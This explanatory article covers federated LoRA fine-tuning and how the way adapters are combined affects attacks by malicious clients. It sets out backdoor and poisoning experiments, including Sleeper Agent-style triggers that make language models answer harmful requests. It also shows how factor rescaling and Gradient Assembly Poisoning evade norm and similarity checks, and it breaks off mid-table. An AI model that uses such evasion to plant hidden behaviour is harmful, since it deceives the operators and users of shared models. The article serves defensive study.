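# How the method of combining LoRA adapters in federated learning affects what malicious clients can do

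## Low-rank adapters, federated fine-tuning and malicious clients

Federated fine-tuning lets many organisations or devices jointly adapt one language model without pooling their data. Each participant, or client, trains on its own private text and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model. The server combines the changes and returns the result. Training and transmitting all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computation and bandwidth, so clients usually train a small add-on instead, most often a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The server's operator never receives the training data and so cannot check directly whether a client trained honestly. Several methods of merging the adapters are in use, and how much a dishonest client can alter the shared model depends partly on which one the server uses.

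### The adapter

Most of a language model's parameters sit in weight matrices, each of which turns an input vector into an output vector. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left each pretrained matrix W frozen and learned a change to it as the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W maps vectors of length d_in to vectors of length d_out, then A is an r × d_in matrix and B is a d_out × r matrix, where r is the rank. A compresses an input x to r numbers, and B expands those into a correction of length d_out, so the layer computes Wx + BAx. The correction therefore always depends on the input through only r numbers and changes the output in at most r independent directions.

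Training normally starts with random Gaussian values in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. The first gradient step changes only B, because the gradient for A contains B as a factor. A fixed constant, α/r, also scales the product, though many formulas leave it out.

*FLoRA* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the savings with an attention matrix in LLaMA-7B, which measures 4096 by 4096 and holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B hold 65,536 numbers each, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of that layer. Hu and colleagues cut the stored checkpoint for GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes with rank 4 adapters on two kinds of attention matrix. Once training ends, the model's owner can add BA into W and discard the factors, since only their product affects what the model does.

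Papers write that product in different orders. Hu and colleagues write BA, while *FLoRA* writes A × B in its introduction and BA in its equations. In both notations, A is the input-side factor, with d_in columns, and B is the output-side factor.

### A round of federated averaging

The standard procedure comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016). Each round, the server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current model. Each client runs several steps of gradient descent on its own data and uploads the result. The server takes a weighted average of the results, which becomes the model for the next round. Client k's weight, p_k, is its share of the training examples, so three clients with 500, 300 and 200 examples get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

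Zhang, Vahidian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building the Federated GPT*, applied this procedure to LoRA under the name FedIT. The large model stays frozen on every client, and only A_k and B_k travel. By analogy with ordinary federated averaging, the change to the shared model ought to be the weighted average of the clients' products:

ΔW = p_1 B_1A_1 + p_2 B_2A_2 + … + p_K B_KA_K

FedIT's server averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately, then multiplies the two averages. The result generally differs from the average of the clients' products BA.

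### Ways of combining adapters

Much of the later work tries to remove that mismatch or to accommodate clients that can support different ranks. Separate averaging, used in FedIT, averages each factor on its own. In a frozen-factor design, such as FFA-LoRA (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*), all clients share one fixed random A and train and send only B. Stacking, used in *FLoRA*, places the clients' factors side by side in a larger adapter whose product equals the weighted sum of the clients' products. SVD-based methods, such as FlexLoRA (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models under Heterogeneous Tasks and Client Resources*), average the full products and then use singular value decomposition to reduce the average to each client's rank. The decomposition splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered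 by size.

Stacking and FlexLoRA already accept adapters of unequal rank. Zero-padding does too, with less computation, by filling the smaller adapters with zeros until all have the same shape. *Heterogeneous LoRA for Federated Fine-tuning of On-Device Foundation Models* (Cho, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents HetLoRA, which uses zero-padding and weights each client by the norm of the product of its adapter matrices. *Exact Aggregation for Federated and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma, 2024) proposes FedEx-LoRA, which still averages the matrices separately but computes the resulting error and adds it to the frozen weights.

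| Method | Client sends | Server computes | Server sends back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate averaging (FedIT) | A_k and B_k | Average of the A's; average of the B's | Both averages |
| Frozen factor (FFA-LoRA) | B_k | Average of the B's | That average |
| Stacking (FLoRA) | A_k and B_k, any rank | A larger pair containing every client's factors, with p_k applied to the A's | The larger pair, whose rank is the sum of the clients' ranks |
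| SVD-based (FlexLoRA) | A_k and B_k, any rank | Average of the products, then its decomposition | The largest pieces, up to each client's rank |
| Residual correction (FedEx-LoRA) | A_k and B_k | Separate averages, plus their error against the averaged product | Both averages and the error term |
| Zero-padding (HetLoRA) | A_k and B_k, any rank | Padded factors, then a weighted average of each | The first r_k dimensions of each |

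In *CFLoRA* (Ma, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the server draws a new mask each round that assigns every rank dimension to one factor, so for each dimension clients train either a column of B or the matching row of A. In *Sefora* (Xia, Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues, 2026), clients send fixed-size random compressions of the product BA, which the server can add up even if the clients' ranks differ.

Designers have argued for these methods mainly on the basis of accuracy, efficiency and privacy. For example, Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B with three clients and averaged accuracy over eight commonsense benchmarks. Their method reached 85.99%, compared with 83.57% for FedIT, 77.35% for FFA-LoRA and 86.37% for LoRA trained centrally. All three clients were honest, so the ranking doesn't show how the methods behave when a client is malicious.

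### The attacker

In the usual threat model, an attacker controls a minority of the clients. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) calls this realistic because federated learning is meant to work with untrusted devices. The attacker controls those clients' data and whatever they upload, and receives the shared model like any other participant. The attacker does not control the server, which runs its combination method correctly. But because the data stay private, a server that weights clients by number of examples cannot check the count each client reports.

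*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) classifies attacks by aim and by method. An untargeted attack tries to make the model worse at its main task, which the operator is likely to notice. A backdoor changes the output only on inputs the attacker has chosen and leaves ordinary performance intact. One example in the paper is a text model that suggests a particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is". Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of the chosen inputs on which the model gives the attacker's intended output. The two methods are data poisoning, which alters the training examples and lets training run normally, and update poisoning, which directly alters the numbers the client uploads. A LoRA client can use either method, and can edit A and B separately.

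Plain averaging offers little protection against edited uploads. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum, a single malicious client can make the result equal any vector it likes. The client subtracts the others' weighted contributions from its target and divides the result by its own weight. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the other updates, which a real client seldom does, but a cruder attack works without them. If 30 equally weighted clients take part and the honest ones are no longer changing much, the attacker can multiply its desired change by 30, and averaging will bring it back to roughly the intended size.

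### Standard defences

Norm clipping is a defense against the multiplication trick. The server measures the length of each update and scales down any that exceeds a limit M. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested it on a small handwriting-recognition network with 30 clients per round, one of them always malicious. The malicious client tried to make the network read certain writers' 7s as 1s. In most rounds, at least 90% of honest updates had a length below 2, and a limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss on the main task. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* reports that when clipping was combined with random noise, settings strict enough to defeat its attack also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. Both experiments predate federated LoRA.

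The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each number across clients instead of the average, which limits the effect of a few extreme values. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed it together with the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging.

Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, selects a single client's update and uses it unchanged. With n clients, of whom at most f are malicious, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the smallest total. Its guarantee requires n to exceed 2f + 2, so ten clients can include at most three attackers. MultiKrum averages several of the best-scoring updates and often works better in practice. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) contains the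 first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

The original guarantees for Krum and the median assume that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. Federated clients usually do not, as McMahan and colleagues stressed from the beginning. An honest hospital with unusual patients may therefore send an update that looks more suspicious than a careful attacker's.

Secure aggregation, by contrast, protects clients from the server. In the protocol of *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), each pair of clients agrees on random masks that cancel when the server adds all the uploads, so the server learns only the sum. According to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), the overhead of the cryptography limits each sum to hundreds of users. Masking also makes it harder to defend against malicious clients. Krum and the median need the individual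 updates, which the masks hide, and enforcing a norm limit requires extra cryptographic proofs that each hidden update is within the limit.

### One product, many pairs of factors

All these defences treat an update as a list of numbers, but different lists can represent the same LoRA update. For example, suppose a layer has one input and one output, and A and B are single numbers. The pairs (B = 2, A = 3), (B = 6, A = 1) and (B = 0.01, A = 600) all have the product 6, so the three adapters change the model in exactly the same way.

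With larger matrices the same freedom takes the form

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

for any invertible r by r matrix R. In the example, R = 3 turns the first pair into the second. At rank 16, R has 256 entries, and a client can choose them after training without altering its own model's behaviour at all. This is factor ambiguity.

A server that works on the factors can treat two clients differently even if their updates have the same effect on the model. Suppose the server clips the pair (B, A) to a maximum length of 5. The pair (2, 3) has length 3.6 and passes unchanged. The pair (6, 1) has the same product but length 6.1, so the server shrinks both numbers, and the product falls from 6 to about 4.1. Distances between clients also depend on the factors, and so does Krum's choice, which is based on those distances. Averaging the two original pairs factor by factor gives (4, 2), whose product is 8, although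 both clients sent a product of 6.

Honest clients do not normally exploit this freedom. In FedIT they start each round from the same A and B and train only briefly, so their factors stay fairly close. But Sun, Li and colleagues point out that two clients can arrive at different combinations of B and A, and they expect the resulting averaging error to grow with more local training steps and more dissimilar data. Honest clients can therefore send unusual-looking factors, and factors that look ordinary may still have a harmful product.

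### Three views of the risk

One view is that low rank limits attackers, because an adapter with few independent directions has little room for a backdoor alongside the legitimate task. Another is that averaging A and B separately hides attacks, because the server handles each matrix on its own while the harm comes from their product. A third is that malicious training leaves statistical traces in A and B that a server can find by comparing clients.

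## The case that low rank limits what an attacker can do

A rank 2 adapter can change a layer's output in only two independent directions. The legitimate task needs those directions, so a malicious client has to fit its backdoor into the same small space, whereas full fine-tuning leaves plenty of room for both. According to this argument, the backdoor will either be weak or reduce ordinary accuracy enough for the operator to notice. The Horus paper, which presents a detector for malicious LoRA clients, also argues that LoRA shrinks the attack surface.

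The claim that low rank limits an attacker doesn't follow from algebra alone. At rank one, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so for an input x the adapter adds b multiplied by the number ax to the layer's output. If a responds to the trigger and little else, and b points towards the attacker's answer, one direction is enough for a backdoor in that layer. Adapters also sit in many layers at once, and rank 2 adapters on two matrices in each of 12 layers have 48 directions between them. The claim is more plausible when applied to training, because gradient descent on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples may learn a backdoor less easily when few directions are available.

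### Why fewer directions might mean weaker backdoors

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, analysed this version for centralised fine-tuning, in which one party trains the model without any averaging. Their main tool is the neural tangent kernel, which is the inner product of the gradients of the model's output on two training examples. A large value means a training step on one example also changes the output on the other, while a value near zero means the model can learn the two separately. In an infinitely wide network the kernel stays constant during training, so the analysis needs only the adapter's starting values.

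At the start only B receives a gradient, which depends on the layer's input only after A has compressed it. If h and h′ are the layer's inputs for two examples, the layer's own contribution to the kernel is

full fine-tuning: hᵀh′

LoRA: hᵀAᵀAh′

The matrix AᵀA has d_in eigenvalues, of which at most r are nonzero. Each nonzero eigenvalue is roughly d_in times the variance of A's entries, or about one third in standard LoRA software, which sets that variance to 1/(3d_in). The layers of BERT-large, the language model in most of the experiments, take 1,024 inputs, so a rank 8 adapter keeps 8 directions at about a third of their strength and loses the other 1,016. With rank 1,024 and variance 1/1,024, LoRA and full fine-tuning would have the same kernel in the infinite-width limit.

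Liang and colleagues then connect the kernel to Fisher information, a matrix that describes how strongly the training data can move the model's parameters in each direction. Its eigenvalues are smaller under LoRA when the rank is below d_in and the variance is below 1/d_in, and both conditions normally hold. They describe the result as a smoother information geometry.

The theory predicts that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning does, but resists untargeted poisoning worse. A backdoor attacker wants the clean and triggered versions of an example to have nearly independent gradients, so that the model learns the trigger without disturbing its ordinary behaviour. Low rank makes this harder because it leaves fewer directions in which to separate the gradients. The same restriction helps an untargeted attacker who flips labels, because when gradients overlap, each wrong label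 does more damage to what the model learns from correct ones.

The theorems concern the kernel of an infinitely wide network at the start of training. The last step, from smoother geometry to fewer usable triggers, is an interpretation and is less rigorous than the algebra before it. According to the theory, the variance of A should also affect both kinds of attack. In the experiments, smaller values helped against backdoors, but the variance made almost no difference to untargeted poisoning. Liang and colleagues suggest that the adapter's weights change too much in real training for the starting variance to determine the outcome.

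### Centralised experiments

The main experiments used BERT-large on two-class language tasks, with rank 8 adapters and five runs per setting. For untargeted poisoning, Liang and colleagues flipped the labels of 5% to 35% of the training examples. LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and the gap widened as the share of flipped labels rose. The gap was small on film-review sentiment and larger on two tasks about matching questions.

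The backdoor experiments added a fixed string to between 0.1% and 0.45% of the training examples, changed those labels to the target class, and measured accuracy on test inputs containing the string. LoRA did better than full fine-tuning by up to 30% on some tasks, though the two were about equal on a grammar task. Varying LoRA's rank from 4 to 512 showed the same trade-off. With 30% of labels flipped, accuracy on the sentiment task fell sharply below about rank 16. With a backdoor in 0.15% of the examples, higher ranks gave worse accuracy on triggered inputs. In these comparisons, however, low-rank LoRA used a learning rate ten times higher than full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA did.

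LoRA's benefit also depended heavily on the attack. Against a backdoor triggered by writing style, accuracy on triggered inputs was 85.5% with LoRA and 75.3% with full fine-tuning. Against a backdoor hidden in the instructions, it was 53.1% with LoRA and 51.4% with full fine-tuning. This second attack succeeded against both models, since both put nearly every input in the target class.

On a generative model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, the advantage was also modest. The attacks trained the model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, using poison in 2% of the examples:

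| Backdoor method | ASR, full fine-tuning | ASR, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 90.91% | 84.85% |
| Sleeper Agent | 92.93% | 88.89% |
| VPI | 86.87% | 84.85% |

All six percentages are whole multiples of 1/99, which suggests the test set had 99 prompts. If so, the differences are six, four and two prompts.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found a clearer effect of rank, but only in a narrow range. The adapters turned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters into a filter for prompt injections, which are inputs that try to hijack a language model. To 546 clean training examples, Lelle added injections that began with a trigger phrase and were labeled "benign". With 25 of these poisoned examples, the average ASR was 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. But at rank 16, 18 or 19 poisoned examples were enough to reach about the same ASR as 25 at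 rank 8, so the attacker needed only six or seven more when the rank was halved. The size of the base model mattered at least as much. With five poisoned examples, the ASR was 58% on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and still zero on the smaller one.

Two other comparisons also found backdoors less effective with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. *SCOUT* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by an average of 6.3 points and also raised ASR. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), a backdoor changed the model's behaviour by 100% after full-rank training and by 60% after LoRA. The full-rank backdoor was also easier to detect consistently in the model's internal activations. One explanation the paper offers is that low rank spreads the backdoor across the available directions. If so, a weaker backdoor may also be harder to find.

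These results support the claim that low rank makes backdoors somewhat harder to learn, but not that the attacker has to give up accuracy on untriggered inputs. In Lelle's results, clean accuracy stayed between 95% and 97% at every rank, and Liang and colleagues saw no loss with either method.

### A short attack in federated training

Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre (2025), in *Watch Out for the Lifespan*, tested the effect of rank in a federated system, where honest clients train the same adapter alongside the attackers and continue after the attack ends. The model was a vision transformer with 85.9 million parameters, pretrained on ordinary photographs. The 100 clients adapted it to EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 satellite images in ten land-use classes. In each of 1,500 rounds, the server picked ten clients at random, clipped their updates to a fixed length and averaged the parameters, which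 for LoRA means averaging A and B separately.

The attackers controlled five clients and poisoned a quarter of each client's images. In the basic attack, they put a 5-by-5-pixel red square in the top left corner of each poisoned image and changed its label to a fixed class. The server chose clients at random, so it received one malicious update every two rounds on average.

The researchers compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 2, 8 and 32, applied to the query and value matrices in the model's attention layers. At rank 2 the clients trained 81,400 parameters, about 73,700 in the adapters and the other 7,700 in a ten-class output layer, so the output layer evidently trained without a rank limit.

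In the first experiment, the attackers took part for 30 rounds and then left. Ordinary accuracy was about 97% in every version. When the attack ended, ASR was 83% at rank 2, 87% at rank 8 and 92% at rank 32. The backdoor also faded sooner at lower ranks. With A3FL, a stronger attack that keeps optimising the trigger during training, ASR stayed above 60% until about round 400 at rank 32 but only until round 90 at rank 8.

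Low rank had this effect because it slowed all learning, including learning of the backdoor, and the model learned the real task first. At rank 2, accuracy reached 95% by round 12, but ASR didn't reach 95% until round 53. At rank 32, accuracy reached that level by round 6 and ASR by round 30. A 30-round attack on the rank 2 model therefore ended while the model was still learning the backdoor.

A better trigger removed most of that delay. A3FL needed only 28 rounds to reach 95% ASR at rank 2, about as long as the red square needed without LoRA. Low rank did seem to hinder Neurotoxin, an attack that avoids the parameters that honest training changes most. In a longer attack at rank 2, its backdoor took longer to learn and faded sooner than the plain red square's. This may be because so small an adapter has few parameters that honest training changes little, but the experiment did not test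 this explanation.

Vuillod and colleagues contrast the slow learning in their experiments with a centralised study of language models by Zhu and colleagues (NeurIPS 2022). In that study, the model also learned the real task before the backdoor, but it learned the backdoor so soon afterwards that ordinary LoRA made no difference. LoRA helped only when Zhu and colleagues joined all the model's weight matrices into one and gave that a single low-rank adapter, a much tighter limit than rank 2 or 8 in every layer.

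### A longer attack reverses the order

The 30-round experiment could not separate the effect of rank on how long the backdoor lasted from the effect of the backdoor's initial strength, because the lower-rank models also started the recovery period with weaker backdoors. Small differences in initial strength mattered a great deal. With full fine-tuning, attacks of 40 and 100 rounds ended at 93.5% and 99.8% ASR, but the backdoor from the longer attack lasted more than three times as long.

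Vuillod and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a 200-round attack, which gave every version time to learn the backdoor thoroughly. The order reversed, with ASR staying above 60% until about round 330 without LoRA, round 760 at rank 32 and round 970 at rank 8. At rank 2 it was still above 60% when the experiment ended at round 1,500. After the attackers left, the backdoor lasted about 130 rounds with full fine-tuning and more than 1,300 at rank 2.

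The backdoor probably lasts longer at low rank because low rank slows forgetting as well as learning. Honest clients have no images with the trigger, so their training never directly corrects the backdoor. It disappears only when honest updates happen to overwrite the weights it depends on, and at low rank the model changes very little once it has learned the main task. After round 500, the typical change in a parameter over 50 rounds was about 50 times smaller at rank 2 than with full fine-tuning, and about five times smaller than at rank 32. In plots of the model's representations just before the output layer, the poisoned images were grouped near the attacker's class at round 200 in both the rank 2 and fully fine-tuned models. A thousand rounds later they were still there at rank 2, but had returned to their true classes in the fully fine-tuned model. The lasting backdoor is therefore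 in the adapters and not just in the unrestricted output layer.

The reversal held for a second transformer design and for two other image datasets, but its size varied. This table gives the last round in which ASR exceeded 60% after a 200-round attack with the red square:

| Setting | No LoRA | Rank 32 | Rank 8 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, 5 attackers | about 330 | about 760 | about 970 | over 1,500 |
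| EuroSAT, 10 attackers | 363 | 812 | 982 | 1,254 |
| EuroSAT, 2 attackers | 369 | 577 | 587 | 589 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB), 5 attackers | 365 | 699 | 887 | 986 |

With two attackers, the difference between ranks nearly vanished. The rank 2 model took 186 rounds to reach 95% ASR, so it had barely learned the backdoor before the attack ended. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of everyday objects, the backdoor at ranks 8 and 32 disappeared almost as soon as the attackers left, and at rank 2 it lasted only 30 rounds longer. Adding adapters to more of each layer also made the backdoor disappear sooner. Clipping may also contribute to the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, because the server applied the same limit to both, and a given length in A and B does not correspond to the same length in the full weights.

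Vuillod and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by resetting 1% of the parameters in A and B to their initial values every five rounds. They chose a different 1% each time, so each parameter was reset once every 500 rounds. Honest clients then retrained the reset parameters on clean data. At rank 2, the backdoor disappeared within a few hundred rounds, and accuracy fell by less than 0.5%. But the resets speed up forgetting only after the attackers have left, because attackers who are still taking part can retrain those parameters too.

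The nearest evidence from language models concerns a different situation. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, started with models whose frozen weights already contained a backdoor, which is also relevant to aggregation methods that merge updates into those weights. Fine-tuning on clean data with LoRA often left the backdoor working, while full fine-tuning removed more of it. For a simplified linear classifier, they proved that a LoRA update suppresses the backdoor if its scaling factor s satisfies

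s > (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the pretrained weights and of the LoRA update, ρ_bd measures the strength of the backdoor, and ρ_eff measures how much better the update fits the clean task than the trigger. In BERT and RoBERTa models, σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_pre, so ordinary LoRA rarely met the condition.

Luong and Chen conclude that the main cause is that the updates are too weak, not that the rank is low. The updates are weak partly because the pretrained model can already do most of the task, which leaves LoRA little to learn. That fits the image experiments, where the adapters stopped changing much once accuracy was high. It also suggests that an operator could make a backdoor disappear sooner by making honest updates larger, without raising the rank.

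### When the server is the attacker

*When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared much higher ranks under a different threat, in which the server was malicious and all the clients were honest. The server used the clients' updates to reconstruct examples resembling their private data, added advertisements for a clinic or counselling centre, and fine-tuned the finished model on the result. No honest training followed, so the experiment measured only how easily the server could insert the backdoor.

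On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the attack success rate at rank 1024 was 93% for both medical and mental-health questions. At rank 512 it fell to 75% and 72%, respectively. The paper attributes the drop to having fewer trainable parameters and to harder optimisation. On the medical questions, the rank 512 model was already worse before any poisoning, with its answers scoring 5.93 out of 10 compared with 7.46 at rank 1024. On the mental-health questions, the two clean models scored about the same, so poor training explains less of the drop there. Rank also limits how much the server can learn from each client's update, so the examples it reconstructed at rank 512 may have been less useful.

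The pattern did not carry over to Qwen3-8B. That model trained stably at low ranks, and its ASR was 84% to 92% at rank 16 and 92% to 100% at ranks 32 to 256. So the LLaMA result doesn't show that rank 512 is a general barrier, and operators rarely use ranks that high.

### Choosing a rank as a defence

Low rank helps a defender mainly by delaying the backdoor. In the EuroSAT experiment, the rank 2 model reached 95% accuracy in round 12, and the attack success rate (ASR) did not start rising until about round 15. An operator who needed a single finished model could have stopped training between those rounds and avoided most of the backdoor. A service that keeps training on new data can't stop early. If attackers stay long enough, low rank will help preserve what they inserted, and the operator will need to reset the adapter or force it to change some other way.

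Rank also does not limit the size of an update, so a client can scale up the product of its A and B matrices to survive averaging as easily at rank 2 as at rank 32. Most of the attacks in these experiments poisoned training data and used gradient descent to learn the backdoor. An attacker who sets A and B directly does not need gradient descent and may need only one direction per layer. These experiments did not test how much low rank hinders that attacker. Results from Liang and colleagues suggest that a very low rank makes untargeted poisoning worse.

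The evidence that low rank prolongs backdoors in federated training comes entirely from experiments on image classifiers in which the server averaged A and B separately. Vuillod and colleagues name language models as the next step, where triggers can be words, sentences or a style of writing. They also did not test other ways of combining the adapters, such as stacking. With stacking, the shared update can have a rank as high as the sum of the clients' ranks, so it need not be low even when each client's rank is.

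## The case that separate averaging hides malicious updates

FedIT's server averages the A and B matrices separately, so it never computes any one client's product BA. According to the second view of the risk, a malicious client can therefore hide a harmful update by sending an A and a B that each look ordinary but have a harmful product. Whether this works depends on what the server checks and on how much of the client's product reaches the shared model, and only the latter can be worked out algebraically.

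### Where a client's update ends up

If n clients have equal weight, separate averaging produces

(1/n)(B_1 + … + B_n) × (1/n)(A_1 + … + A_n) = (1/n²) × (the sum of B_iA_j over all i and j)

With ten clients, the sum has 100 terms, each with weight 0.01. Ten are products that a single client trained, and the other 90 are cross terms, which combine one client's B with another client's A. An exact average would give each client's own product a weight of 0.1 and contain no cross terms. Gupta, Shanker and Sethi (2026), in *Amortizing Federated Adaptation*, prove the version for clients with unequal weights p_i, where a client's own product has weight p_i² and each cross term has weight p_ip_j. They add that a cross term matches no adaptation a client could have trained, because its two matrices were trained on different data.

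Separate averaging does not necessarily shrink the weight of malicious client m's update by a further factor of n, because the client's matrices also appear in many of the cross terms. All the terms containing B_m add up to (1/n)B_mĀ, where Ā is the average of all clients' A matrices. If every client's A is close to a shared starting matrix, then Ā is close to A_m and the total is about (1/n)B_mA_m, so the update has about the same weight as in an exact average.

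An expansion by Ma and colleagues shows exactly where the two methods part. Let B and A be the shared matrices at the start of a round, and let ΔB_i and ΔA_i be client i's changes to them. Under either method the new update is

BA + mean(ΔB_i) A + B mean(ΔA_i) + last term

The last term is mean(ΔB_i) × mean(ΔA_i) with separate averaging and mean(ΔB_iΔA_i) with an exact average. The other terms are the same, so a harmful change to B alone, or to A alone, passes through both methods equally well.

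Within a single round, at least, separate averaging weakens harm that exists only in the interaction between a client's changes to the two matrices. This counts against the view that separate averaging favours the attacker. Suppose the honest clients have stopped changing much and one client in ten sends large changes to both matrices. Its interaction term ΔB_mΔA_m gets a weight of 0.01 under separate averaging and 0.1 under an exact average. If two clients in ten send the same changes, the weights are 0.04 and 0.2. Over many rounds, the attacker can still move both shared matrices, and the product of the averages then becomes harmful.

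### How similar the A matrices are

The approximation with a shared A holds well early in training because B starts at zero, so the first gradient step does not change A. *Stabilized Fine-Tuning with LoRA in Federated Learning* (2026) shows that even clients that start with different random A matrices all hold the average of those matrices after the first aggregation.

A changes after that, but often only slightly. In a test with two clients and LLaMA2-7B, *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) found that A stayed largely unchanged, and that the clients' A matrices resembled each other only when they had the same starting values. *What Should Federated LoRA Share?* (2026) found that the row space of A, the set of input directions the adapter responds to, also stayed near its starting point, and that the small changes clients learned had little in common.

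Other measurements found larger changes in A. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that the A matrices of RoBERTa models were similar but not identical after local training, and measurably different from their starting values. In *Align Before Aggregation*, Qiao, Cao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B with eight clients and scored how well each client's input directions matched the server's, with 1 for a perfect match. By round 10 the median score was well below 1, even when all clients had the same rank. But their server used FlexLoRA, which computes a new A by singular value decomposition every round, so part of the mismatch may come from the server.

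The blind spot is small as long as the clients' A matrices stay close, because their products then differ almost entirely through B. A random A with thousands of columns and only a few rows has rows that are nearly equal in length and nearly perpendicular, so multiplying the B matrices by it scales their lengths by nearly the same factor and barely changes the angles between them. A server that compares the B matrices therefore gets nearly the same relative distances as one that compares the products. The blind spot grows as the A matrices drift apart, or when a malicious client deliberately moves its own A.

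### Changing the average without changing the product

Factor ambiguity gives that client a way to exploit separate averaging that has no counterpart under an exact average. Take a layer with one input and one output, so that each client sends two numbers, (b, a). Nine honest clients send (0.1, 1). The tenth wants to contribute a product of 1, ten times the honest size, and can factor it however it likes:

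| Tenth client sends | Its product | Exact average | Separate averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| (0.1, 10) | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

In the second row the shared update is five times larger, although the tenth client's product hasn't changed. Cross terms that combine the tenth client's b of 10 with the honest clients' a of 1 account for 0.90 of the 0.99. In the last row the tenth client flips the signs of both its a and its b, which doesn't change its product but wipes out the shared update, including everything the honest clients learned.

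Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FedRot-LoRA*, give an exact formula for the gap:

separate − exact = −(1/2n²) × (the sum of (B_i − B_j)(A_i − A_j) over all i and j)

The gap is zero if all the A matrices are the same or all the B matrices are the same. This is why there is no gap in the first row, where every a is 1, or in the third, where every b is 0.1. In the second row, 18 of the ordered pairs contribute 9.9 × (−0.9) each, which gives a gap of 0.80.

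With full matrices, a client can multiply B by a number c and divide A by c. If the honest A matrices are close together, the client's effect on the shared update grows by a factor of almost c. This resembles the known attack of scaling up an update so that it survives averaging, but the client's product BA doesn't change, so a check of that product would find nothing wrong.

A check of b would reveal the malicious update, because the honest clients send 0.1 and a value of 10 stands out. A limit on the length of B would reduce that value. Limiting both matrices also limits their product, because the length of BA is at most the length of B times the length of A. But if the server lets each matrix be three times its usual length, the product can be nine times its usual length.

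Limits on length don't restrict direction. The pair (−1, −1) has the same length as (1, 1), and a B of ordinary length can push the layer's output in any direction. Limiting each matrix's distance from the average is stricter and would catch the flipped signs, since every honest a is 1. It also restricts what separate averaging can add. The formula for the gap implies that if every A lies within a distance t_A of some common matrix, and every B within t_B of another, the two averages differ by at most t_A × t_B. But honest B matrices tend to be small and scattered early in training, and a limit loose enough to accept them all then lets a malicious client choose almost any direction.

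A test by Zhang and colleagues shows how much damage harmless-looking factors can do. After each round of local training, every client applied its own random rotation to B and the opposite rotation to A, which left their product unchanged. Accuracy was close to guessing on both MNLI, a three-class inference task (31.8%, compared with 87.6% when the clients aligned their factors instead), and SST-2, a two-class sentiment task (54.1%, compared with 95.4%). The rotations would not have affected an exact average. All the clients were honest and all of them rotated, so the test doesn't show what one malicious client in ten could do.

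### Gradient Assembly Poisoning

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, argue that separate averaging hides malicious updates and demonstrate an attack they call Gradient Assembly Poisoning. They assume the server tests A and B separately, by their norms or their similarity to other clients' matrices, and, to save work, does not test their product. They also argue that small changes can add up across many layers without any single layer looking odd, and over many rounds without being noticeable in any one round.

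The attacker prepares a harmful adapter in advance. Malicious clients send matrices that gradually move the shared A and B towards it. They keep each matrix about as close to the average, and to its previous value, as an honest client's would be.

The server receives each client's A and B in full, for every layer and in every round. It could therefore compute each client's product BA, which secure aggregation would prevent, but separate averaging has no step that does so. The server does not have the clients' training data and cannot directly read the intended behaviour out of a matrix, whether A, B or BA. It can, however, run the shared model on test prompts.

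Dong and colleagues used ten clients, two of them malicious and working independently, with all ten taking part in every round. The clients fine-tuned five models on Dolly-15k, a public set of 15,000 instructions and answers. The adapters had rank 16, or rank 8 for the largest model, and covered all the linear layers. Dong and colleagues then sorted each model's test answers into five classes, including "explicit poisoning" and "functional collapse", which means an unusable answer:

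| Model | Poisoned answers, clean | Poisoned answers, attacked | Unusable answers, clean | Unusable answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.43% | 6.55% | 6.93% | 2.85% |
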